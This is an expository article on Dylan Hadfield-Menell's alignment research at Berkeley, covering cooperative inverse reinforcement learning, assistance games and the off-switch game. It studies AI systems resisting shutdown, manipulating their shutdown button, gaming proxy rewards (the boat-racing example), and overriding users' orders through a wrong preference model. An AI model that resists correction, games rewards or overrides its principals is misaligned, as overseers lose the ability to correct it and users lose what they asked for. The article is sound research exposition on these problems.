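# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's alignment research at Berkeley, 2014 to 2021

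## Hadfield-Menell at Berkeley and the problem of stating a goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values of the people they serve. He is an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to his faculty page. As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he wrote a series of papers with his advisers on one problem: people who build a machine have to give it a goal, and the goal they write down is rarely quite what they want.

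The papers propose a common remedy, in which a machine treats its stated goal as evidence of what people want and stays uncertain about the rest. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formally modelled a person and a robot working towards a goal that only the person knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) used that kind of model to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applied the idea to goals that engineers write by hand, and a 2018 paper on incomplete contracts connected the problem to economics and law.

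### From robot planning to alignment

Hadfield-Menell began his doctorate in 2013, according to *Our People*, the staff and alumni list of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He had earned a master's degree at MIT with the roboticists Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, and at first he continued to work on robotics. His advisors were Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Anca Dragan, who studies how robots can work with and around people; and Pieter Abbeel, who had developed learning algorithms that let helicopters fly aerobatics.

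In an early robotics paper, *Modular Task and Motion Planning in Belief Space* (2015), Hadfield-Menell, Groshev and colleagues planned long tasks for a simulated robot that did not know exactly where objects were. If the most likely arrangement of the scene allows the robot no way to grasp an object, it should move something. If a grasp is possible but the robot is too unsure of the arrangement, it should look again. The alignment papers use the same mathematics of acting under uncertainty, but the unknown is a person's goal instead of an object's location. He kept working on robotics after he turned to alignment. The survey *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (2020) lists two more of his planning papers from 2016, one of them with Russell.

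Hadfield-Menell's change of subject began in 2014. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), he recalled that an adviser came back from sabbatical towards the end of his first year and started talking about value alignment and existential risk. About a year later he made this his main subject. In a second Future of Life Institute interview, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he put the adviser's return at the start of his second year. The topic was awkward to publish on at the time. On the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021, he described some of the motivation for the 2016 paper as the kind of thing that could not have got through peer review in 2015.

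CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), a notice dated 29 August 2016, announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, to launch the centre under Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) listed Abbeel and Dragan among the co-investigators and collaborators, so all three of Hadfield-Menell's advisers belonged to the centre from the start. The funder hoped that a centre at a university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career on it. In a statement quoted by Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Russell also hoped to find "excellent PhD students and postdocs". Conn cited the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an example of the research the centre would do. Hadfield-Menell, its first author, had by then been a doctoral student for three years.

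The early student group was small, and its members worked on each other's problems. CHAI's *Spotlights*, a page from about 2017, profiles four of them and mentions weekly research meetings. Smitha Milli, while still an undergraduate, had worked with Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan on how obedient a robot should be. Vael Gates, a neuroscience student, and Hadfield-Menell both worked on a project led by Jaime Fernández Fisac to develop a way of solving the cooperative model that drew on cognitive science. In its progress report four years after the launch, CHAI (2020) presented the students' model, the assistance game, as a formal version of the centre's general approach to AI. In this game, the human and robot share the human's goal, but the robot has to learn what it is.

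Hadfield-Menell also had a tie to OpenAI during these years. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists both OpenAI and CHAI under his name, and the acknowledgments of his thesis list OpenAI among its funders. The thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, is dated summer 2021, although CHAI's alumni list gives 2020 as the end of his doctorate. Russell and Dragan co-chaired his committee, and the other members were Abbeel and the roboticist Ken Goldberg. He became an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021. The MIT School of Engineering's page announcing the appointment, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, still lists robot task and motion planning among his interests.

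### What a reward function leaves out

Writing step-by-step instructions for a robot to cross a cluttered room is very hard, so AI researchers settled on having a person state a goal and an optimisation algorithm work out the behaviour. Hadfield-Menell compares such algorithms to compilers, the programs that turn readable code into instructions a machine can run. The goal is often a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions.

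The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s that the world can be in, a set of actions a, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward U(s, a). Many textbooks write the reward as r or R. The thesis has U, because R is the robot in these papers and H is the human. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best one follows from two equations:

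Q(s, a) = U(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting everything that follows, and V(s) is the value of being in state s if one acts well from then on. The thesis often uses a coffee-making robot as an example, which can be worked through here with invented numbers. The robot can immediately brew a cup worth 6 from yesterday's grounds, or spend a step grinding fresh beans, which earns 0, and then brew a cup worth 10. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, grinding is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot grinds. If γ is 0.5, grinding is worth only 5, so the robot uses the old grounds.

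The 6 and the 10 are inputs that somebody wrote down, and they may be wrong. The true reward is what the person wants, and the proxy reward is the imperfect version given to the machine. In one of the thesis's examples, H writes a proxy that ranks drinks, and R uses it to buy beans, choose brewing methods and mix ingredients. R then discovers black-market growers who are cheap but environmentally destructive, and spends the savings on fancy equipment. The coffee gets a little better and the score goes up, but H is worse off because the flavour was not worth the damage. Hadfield-Menell calls this overoptimization, which means pursuing a proxy so far that the true reward falls.

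Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a real example, a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell's thesis contrasts this with failures caused by limited capability, such as fatal crashes involving Tesla's autopilot, some of which better computer vision could prevent. A better optimiser would only have circled the targets more efficiently. Hadfield-Menell expects the harm from bad goals to grow with capability, because people will give stronger systems more important jobs and because those systems will be better at finding where the proxy differs from the intended goal.

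His main real-world example is the recommendation system that maximises engagement and ends up promoting polarising or addictive material. This case is less clear-cut than the boat example. He concedes in a footnote that even a perfect definition of "good" engagement would leave open how to get companies to adopt it, so some of the harm may come from what the companies want rather than from a mistake in stating it.

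### Working out the goal from behaviour

If R cannot rely on the written goal, it can treat the true goal as a hidden fact about the world. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) models such facts as part of a hidden state. R receives observations whose probabilities depend on that state, and it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each observation, R multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation was in that state, then rescales so that the total is 1. (If the state can also change between observations, R first updates its belief to account for the change.) A classic result is that the best action depends only on the current belief, so R can forget the rest of its history. Efficient methods exist for solving MDPs, but nobody has an efficient general method for the class of problems that includes POMDPs.

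To use this on goals, R needs a model of how a person's goal affects what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a reward and produces actions. Russell had worked on IRL with Andrew Ng as early as 2000. Let θ stand for what H likes. The thesis mostly builds on the common assumption that H takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a; θ)), where β measures how reliably H picks the best option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare.

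In the coffee example, again with made-up numbers, H likes either lattes or black coffee, and R thinks the two equally likely. The preferred drink is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β is 2. A person who likes lattes then orders one about 88 per cent of the time. After a single latte order, R's probability that H likes lattes rises from 50 to 88 per cent. After ten mornings with eight latte orders and two black coffee orders, the odds that H likes lattes are more than 160,000 to one. R now has good reason to treat the two black coffee orders as mistakes and to serve a latte whatever H orders. If the model is right, H gets the preferred drink more often this way than from a robot that always obeys.

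But suppose H has a weekly calorie budget and orders black coffee after a heavy dinner. The two orders were deliberate, but R's model cannot represent the budget, so R has learned to override the choices H made most carefully. Observing H on more mornings does not help. Hadfield-Menell shows that when a robot's model of preferences lacks something the person cares about, the robot can keep making some wrong choices however much data it collects. Enough observation can reveal the transition probabilities of an MDP, but learning a goal also requires an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour, and that assumption can be false. In Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, an interview from around the time he finished, he said less formally that where no outside fact settles the right answer, one has to ask who built the system and what they want it to do.

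Plain IRL has another defect: it recovers the reward from the person's point of view. A robot that watches H get up, wash and drink a coffee, and then adopts the reward it has inferred, will wash its own face and try to drink the coffee, when H wanted it to have the coffee ready. The fix is a minor tweak, as Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP. The model needs two actors, with the reward attached to the human's welfare whichever of them acts.

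He thought the deeper problem was that IRL treats the human as unaware that the robot is watching. People who know they are being watched act differently, often to make themselves understood. On the first morning with a coffee machine, the human can just order a drink or spend five minutes on a form about their taste in coffee. Filling out the form is worthwhile only if it leads to better coffee on later days, which it won't if the robot already knows their taste. So what the human does depends on what the robot believes. An ordinary POMDP cannot express this, because its observations depend on the state of the world and not on the observer's beliefs. Language is an even clearer example. A robot doing IRL could learn from a person's speech how the person would like it to talk, but it could not treat the words as a description of what they want. Once the human chooses actions partly to teach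 and the robot interprets them as teaching, the two are playing a game, which the 2016 paper set out to define.

### The three claims of the thesis

Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, "The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence", arranges the papers as one argument. Its title borrows from economics, where an agent acts for a principal and is supposed to serve the principal's goals.

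His first claim is that incomplete or incorrect incentives create a value alignment problem between a system and its principals. Two results support this. The one about missing preferences goes back to the obedience paper with Milli. The other, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), written with Simon Zhuang, gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person much worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in their 2018 paper on contracts that even careful engineers cannot simply write complete goals, which is why both results matter. They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", as gaps are in contracts between people.

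The thesis's second claim is that systems that respond to uncertainty about the intended goal can ease the problem, in theory and in practice. The theoretical argument relies on the off-switch game, where uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept oversight. For practical evidence, the thesis uses inverse reward design and later work with Ellis Ratner and Dragan. In the later work, people write a separate proxy reward for each environment and the robot combines them. Participants in a study found this took less mental effort than the usual way of designing a reward.

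The third claim is that value alignment problems can be modelled as assistance games. The simplest of these is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which has one human who knows a fixed goal and one robot that does not. The 2016 paper is the main support for this claim. A follow-up with Dhruv Malik and others adapted POMDP algorithms to solve such games faster.

This last claim comes with a warning, which Hadfield-Menell develops from work with Lawrence Chan. Suppose H does not yet know which coffee they like. H orders, R decides what to pour, and R never sees whether H enjoyed it. H can tell R through a simple code, ordering the same drink again if it was good and switching at random if it was bad. A robot that knows the code can do as well as the best possible learner who tastes the coffee directly, but one that has the code backwards, and takes a repeated order for a complaint,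 will steer H towards the worst drink on the menu. R cannot tell from the orders alone which code H is using. Hadfield-Menell left open whether a robot can take advantage of teaching when it occurs and still come with strong guarantees when it does not. He suspected that the problem is easier where the human's actions at least occasionally have some direct effect of their own.

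## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed CIRL, the simplest assistance game, as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. CIRL adds a second actor to a Markov decision process, one who shares the reward but cannot see it.

### The parts of the game

A CIRL game consists of:

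- S, the set of world states s, which both players see
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human H and the robot R, which may differ
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, of which one applies for the whole game and only H sees which
- U(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
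- P₀(s, θ), a prior over starting states and parameters, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from the prior. At each step, the players observe the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's action. R bases its choices on past states and actions, and H can also use θ. R cannot use past rewards, so it cannot infer θ from them. A solution is a pair of policies, and the best pair maximizes the expected discounted sum of U.

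H will accept a small loss now if a better-informed R will make up for it later, and R will watch or experiment for the same reason. The definition does not explicitly require H to teach or R to learn. Hadfield-Menell later called H's behaviour pedagogic, meaning that H acts partly to teach R the goal. Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, but the human in that model was part of the environment and had no reason to teach.

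The shared reward also distinguishes the game from the principal-agent problems of economics. An employee has desires of their own, whereas R shares H's reward and lacks only information about θ. The model therefore assumes that engineers can build a machine that pursues H's reward once it has learned what that reward is.

### Turning two players into one

In the general version of this problem, a decentralised POMDP, each player sees things the other does not, so each has to form beliefs about what the other has seen and believes. General algorithms for it take doubly exponential time in the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because H's only private information is θ, which H learns before play starts.

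Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the two players with one imaginary coordinator, a technique from control theory. The coordinator sees only what both players see, so it doesn't know θ. At each step it gives R an action and H a decision rule, a table listing what to do for each possible θ. H looks up the true θ and takes the action listed there. Any pair of policies in the original game has a matching policy for the coordinator that earns the same reward.

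The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). There are |S|·|Θ| hidden states, so a game with 100 world states and 5 possible goals has 500. As in any POMDP, the coordinator needs to remember only its current belief, and its belief about θ is the same as R's because both have seen the same things. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through R's belief about θ. H has also seen the same events, so H can work out what R believes and choose what to teach it accordingly.

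The remaining difficulty is the number of decision rules. If H has |A_H| actions, there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules, and the coordinator can pair each with any of R's actions.

### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's main example, the human, H, first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot, R, sees what H made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The reward is θp + (1 − θ)q, where p is the number of paperclips and q the number of staples, so only staples matter at θ = 0 and only paperclips at θ = 1. R initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

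R moves last and will learn nothing more, so it should act as if θ were equal to the average of its belief. Suppose R assumes that H is an expert who makes whatever is worth most at that moment. If H makes two staples, R infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. R then expects 90 staples to be worth 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 and 50 of each item to be worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If H makes one of each, R infers that θ is exactly 0.5. In that case 90 of either kind are worth only 45, so R makes 50 of each.

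Suppose that θ is really 0.49, so that H very slightly prefers staples:

| H makes | Worth to H now | R then makes | Worth to H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples (expert choice) | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

H gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second. Counting what both players make, H is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The mixed option is at least as good as the staples when θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as the paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92. So H should make one of each when θ is in [41/92, 51/92], or roughly between 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

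The robot's replies are still best when the human follows the new rule, so neither player has a reason to change. But if the robot expects an expert, the human can do better by following a rule other than the expert's. IRL usually assumes expert demonstrations, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break that assumption to teach faster.

The example proves that expert behaviour can be suboptimal, though the loss in this case is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert's rule yields a total of 69, compared with about 69.3 for the better rule.

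### Driving lessons on a grid

A simulated experiment produced much larger differences. H steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time while R watched. R then took over the steering from a random cell. A cell's reward depended on how close it was to a few landmarks, or features, whose positions both players knew. Only H knew the weights, which set how good or bad each landmark was.

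R used a standard form of IRL that looks for weights under which H's path would be typical, judging by how much time the path spent near each landmark. An expert H drove straight to the best cell and stayed there, which taught R where the best cell was and little else. An instructive H first worked out how much time near each landmark R would expect to see if it knew the true weights. H then chose the path τ that maximised

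φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the path's time near each landmark, φ_θ is the time R would expect, and η sets how much H cares about teaching compared with collecting reward. In the paper's illustration, the instructive path visits both good areas on the map.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 sets of weights for a version with 3 features and another with 10, and tried both kinds of demonstration on each set. They measured regret, the reward R lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell reports in the thesis that instructive demonstrations cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. With 10 features, R could evidently act much better without getting the whole reward right, since its estimate was still poor and the distance from the true reward fell only from 15.3 to 13.3.

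A follow-up varied how reliable R assumed H to be, and regret was lowest when R assumed a moderate amount of error. If R assumes that H moves at random, R learns nothing from H's path. If R assumes that H is perfect, many different rewards predict the same path, and H cannot signal which one is true.

H was a computer program throughout, and it had full access to R's learning algorithm. The experiment therefore measures what an ideal teacher could achieve, and a real person would probably achieve less.

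### A faster method and a cooking game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to avoid listing H's decision rules. POMDP algorithms usually plan backwards from the end of the game, so at each step they already have R's planned reply to everything H might do. Because H knows θ, the algorithm can use these replies to calculate H's best action for each θ directly and discard the others. This reduces the number of options per step from |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| to |A_R|, and it loses nothing because H would never take the discarded actions.

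They tested the method on a cooking game in which H wants one of several recipes and cannot tell R which. With two ingredients, each player has three actions: prepare either ingredient or do nothing. The coordinator then has 27 options per step with two recipes and 2,187 with six. With three recipes, the standard exact method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11, making it about 3,500 times faster. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in about 0.3 seconds. The new method also works when H makes mistakes, as long as H is more likely to choose better actions in some known way.

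The faster method let Malik and colleagues study good teaching in a less artificial task. In one game, a sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. R starts with the meat, which both recipes need. An H who ignores R's uncertainty might also begin with a shared ingredient, leaving R to guess the dish. In the CIRL solution, H prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but R can infer that H wants a sandwich, because H would have started on the tomatoes for soup. The CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

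Teaching also worked fairly well when R's model of H was wrong. In a game with four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when H taught, even if H made some mistakes. When H did not teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with a rational H and 40 per cent with an error-prone one. A pilot study found some signs that people do teach this way, though Malik and colleagues described it as very preliminary.

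### When the players have not agreed on a code

The best pair of policies depends on H and R coordinating perfectly before H sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a human to follow the agreed policy, and left for later work the question of how two independent players reach such an agreement.

Hadfield-Menell uses an example in the thesis to show how much depends on H and R sharing a convention. Suppose that H gives a demonstration on a map without lava, and R must later choose between a map with lava and one without. H either likes lava or dislikes it equally strongly, and the training map has two equally good routes. If H picks a route at random, R learns nothing about H's preference and has to guess. Neither player can do better by changing alone, because R has no reason to infer anything from the route and H has no reason to choose it carefully. If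 they agree that the first route means "likes lava", R is always right. The opposite convention works just as well, but if H uses one and R uses the other, R is always wrong.

In the cooking game, H's signals also had to help make dinner, which limited how arbitrary they could be. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a case without that limit in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), where H is still learning what H likes. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. H suggests arms, R chooses which to pull, and only H sees the payouts.

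The thesis gives a simple example of why R must allow for H's learning. H likes either coffee or tea but doesn't know which. The right drink gives H a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and making the drink takes 0.1 off H's reward. If R watches H's first choice and serves that drink from then on, H gets an average of 0.5 a day. Left alone, H would learn from the first cup and get 0.9 a day. The best plan is for R to make a drink on the first day so that H learns the preference, and to let H make one on the second day so that R learns it too. After that, R can serve the right drink and H gets 1 a day.

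Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of help can work quite generally. If H most often suggests the arm that has done best so far, R can try every arm occasionally, with decreasing frequency, and otherwise pull the arm H has suggested most. The average loss then shrinks towards zero. But if R never explores and H simply follows past rewards, the two can settle permanently on a bad arm.

They also found that a person who learns badly alone can be easy to help. Without help, an H who uses the code described earlier, repeating a good choice and switching at random after a bad one, never settles on the best arm. But in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this H and a trained R had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. When R instead assumed that H already knew the best arm, regret doubled. Four of the five kinds of learner tested did worse with an R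 that made this assumption than with no help. One robot, trained to help a learner who usually picks the arm that has done best so far, improved the results of all four imperfect learners. All of these learners were standard algorithms, so it remains unclear which model would suit a real person.

### Hadfield-Menell's assessment in 2021

On AXRP in 2021, Hadfield-Menell described a trade-off between how much H can communicate and how badly things go when R misunderstands. Copying what a person does is fairly safe, since people mostly act in line with what they want and the damage is limited to the mistakes a person would make. A private code can carry far more information. For example, H could ignore the goal of a training maze and use left and right turns to spell out a reward function in binary, but R would have to know the code. He said this turns the original difficulty into "a preference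 specification specification problem".

He was also cautious about the assumption that H knows a fixed θ. If θ stands for what would be good for a person overall, it may stay the same, but the person hardly knows it. They may know what they feel like today, but that changes. Things people care about can also be missing from θ. For example, a social network may have data on how much people use it but none on how much they regret doing so.

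He called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. They let researchers compare pairs of strategies and ask what R could learn from each. He expected systems built this way to have practical benefits, such as better support for continuing human oversight, but he did not think that building them with the technology of the time would by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. A system capable enough to pose such a threat would need to track its uncertainty about goals far better than was possible with the inference methods of 2021, and he saw the theory as a reason to invest in those methods.

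### Larger games, 2025 and 2026

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. H and R build a house together in a version of Minecraft, and only H can see the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

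A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks R placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best variant built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what H will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan. With this method, R built 27 per cent of the house, and a simulated H needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

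The team then trained R with a more realistic simulated human, based on recordings of five people, and tested it with real players, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert got 1.7, and the expert got 4.0. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with R than when they built alone. They were impressed that R learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

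These results resolve part of Hadfield-Menell's doubt about inference, at least for a game where the designers can list what a goal consists of. They do not solve the coordination problem, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained R to help a fixed model of H, which never adjusts its teaching to what R believes. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. They expect this to reward clarifying questions but have not tested it.

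Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues addressed the coordination problem in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). In their setting, H and R play repeatedly without first agreeing on what H's actions mean, and H may want something different in each round. H sees the current θ and acts, R sees only the action and responds, and both then see the reward. H repeatedly works out a good joint plan but rarely changes it, so R has time to learn the matching responses by trial and error.

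Over enough rounds, the pair is guaranteed to average at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have received. The total shortfall from that level over T rounds grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), or the square root of T if the players start with a shared table linking sequences of H's actions to policies for R. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

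R can learn the code here because it sees the reward after each round, which it never does in the bandit game. The guarantee also requires H to follow the prescribed algorithm, and nobody has shown that people would.

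## The off-switch game, 2016 to 2017

A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. The same is true for almost any other goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a very short CIRL game to look for a design that gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone. If the robot is unsure what the human wants, it can learn something useful from the human's decision to press the switch.

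### Corrigibility and indifference

A system that accepts correction is usually called corrigible. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set four requirements for such a system. It must at least let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them do so. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

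They studied a small version of the problem, a system with a shutdown button. The programmers write an ordinary goal U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a second goal U_S that rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to have the system pursue U_N until someone presses the button and U_S afterwards. But the system then has an incentive to prevent the press if shutdown is worth too little to it, or to cause the press if shutdown is worth too much, perhaps by doing harm until the programmers press the button.

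Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed making the system indifferent:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

Here a₁ is what the system does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and f(a₁) adjusts the shutdown reward so that the system expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed. The system now shuts down on command and has no incentive to make a press more or less likely, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it writes software for construction machines, it will not spend a minute making them stop on command, because f compensates for any value it loses by leaving that out.

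Indifference also rewards a system for arranging to have its button pressed when the outcome is bad. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and f raises the pressed case to 10 as well. The system builds the arm because that raises its expected value from 5 to 10.

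Soares and colleagues briefly considered uncertainty about the goal as an alternative and thought it unpromising. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

### Why a rational H makes waiting safe

In the off-switch game, R is considering an action a, which is worth U_a to H. H knows U_a, while R has only a belief about it. R moves first and has three options:

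- do a at once, bypassing H, which is worth U_a
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose a and wait, after which H either lets R go ahead (worth U_a) or switches it off (worth 0)

Let π(U_a) be the probability that H lets R go ahead. R's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U_a) U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of R's best alternative. A rational H allows the action when U_a is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting gives R all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. Waiting is never worse than acting, which includes the bad outcomes, or switching off, which gives up the good ones. It is strictly better whenever R assigns any nonzero probability to the action being good and any nonzero probability to it being bad.

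Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot R acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If R waits, the human H allows the action only when it is worth +10, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. R's incentive to wait, Δ, is therefore 6 − 2 = 4.

Waiting benefits R only because H's choice depends on U_a. If lightning hit the switch at random and left R running with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U_a], which never exceeds the larger of E[U_a] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this case to the indifference results. A robot that treats the button as a random event can at best be indifferent to it, because it learns nothing about the goal from a press.

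R may also be unsure about U_a for reasons unrelated to H's preferences. Even if R knew exactly what H likes, it could lack a fact that H knows and choose an action that H knows would be disastrous.

### When H makes mistakes

If H makes the wrong choice with probability e, H blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. In the example, waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. A robot this unsure should therefore defer to H even if H is fairly unreliable. But if R is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting is worth only 10(1 − e), so any chance of error makes waiting worse than acting. Likewise, if R is certain that the action is worth −10, it should switch itself off rather than risk H allowing the action.

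Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear job and the passenger has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

They also derived a formula for the case where R's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(C)

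The slope dπ/dU measures how much more likely H is to allow an action as the action's value rises, and E averages this slope over R's belief. C is the event that H overrules R's best guess, either by switching R off when μ is positive and R would otherwise act, or by letting R go ahead when μ is negative and R would otherwise switch itself off.

The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[dπ/dU]. If μ is positive, the best alternative is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves σ²E[dπ/dU] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that H switches R off. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and μE[π] equals −|μ| times the probability that H lets R go ahead.

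The first term in the formula is what R gains because H's choices track the value of the action. The second is what R would lose if H overruled it at random. If μ = 2 and H tosses a coin, the slope is zero and Δ is −1, however unsure R is. If H is rational instead, Δ is about 3.1 when σ is 10 but less than 0.01 when σ is 1. A confident robot therefore has only a very weak reason to wait for a rational H. The game assumes no penalty for asking, and even a small one would outweigh that reason.

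Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption of a normal distribution. They treated an H who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal, and showed that R's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and H's reliability in each case. R should wait rather than act when the expected harm that H prevents is greater than the expected benefit that H blocks.

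This separates two mistakes that a single error rate combines. Suppose the bad outcome in the example is −100 instead of −10. The expected loss is 0.6 if H blocks one good action in ten, and 4 if H allows one bad action in ten.

### Uncertainty makes R less useful

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should make R as unsure as possible. They simulated a designer who programs R for unknown customers. The designer knows how tastes vary among customers, and R gets a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can make R more deferential by having it treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

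Δ rises as R becomes more uncertain, but after a point the value to the customer falls. That value is highest when R is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. R has to choose which action to propose, and if it gives too little weight to the evidence, it will propose the wrong one. The value falls faster when R has more actions to choose from, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected oversight to be harder to secure for systems that make more complex decisions.

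### When R has the wrong model of H

The theorem about a rational H assumes that R's belief about U_a is reasonable. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the case where R has to form that belief from H's orders and may have the wrong model. H repeatedly orders an action, and R either obeys or does what it thinks H would prefer.

If R's model is right, the best robot always obeys a perfectly rational H but sometimes overrules one who makes mistakes, as in the earlier latte example. But suppose R scores drinks by a weighted sum of the coffee and milk in them, and the menu has a small, a medium and a large latte in equal steps. Unless the weights score all three equally, either the small or the large scores highest. R's model therefore cannot explain why H would order a medium, so R overrules the order. The same happens to the coffee drinker with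 a calorie budget.

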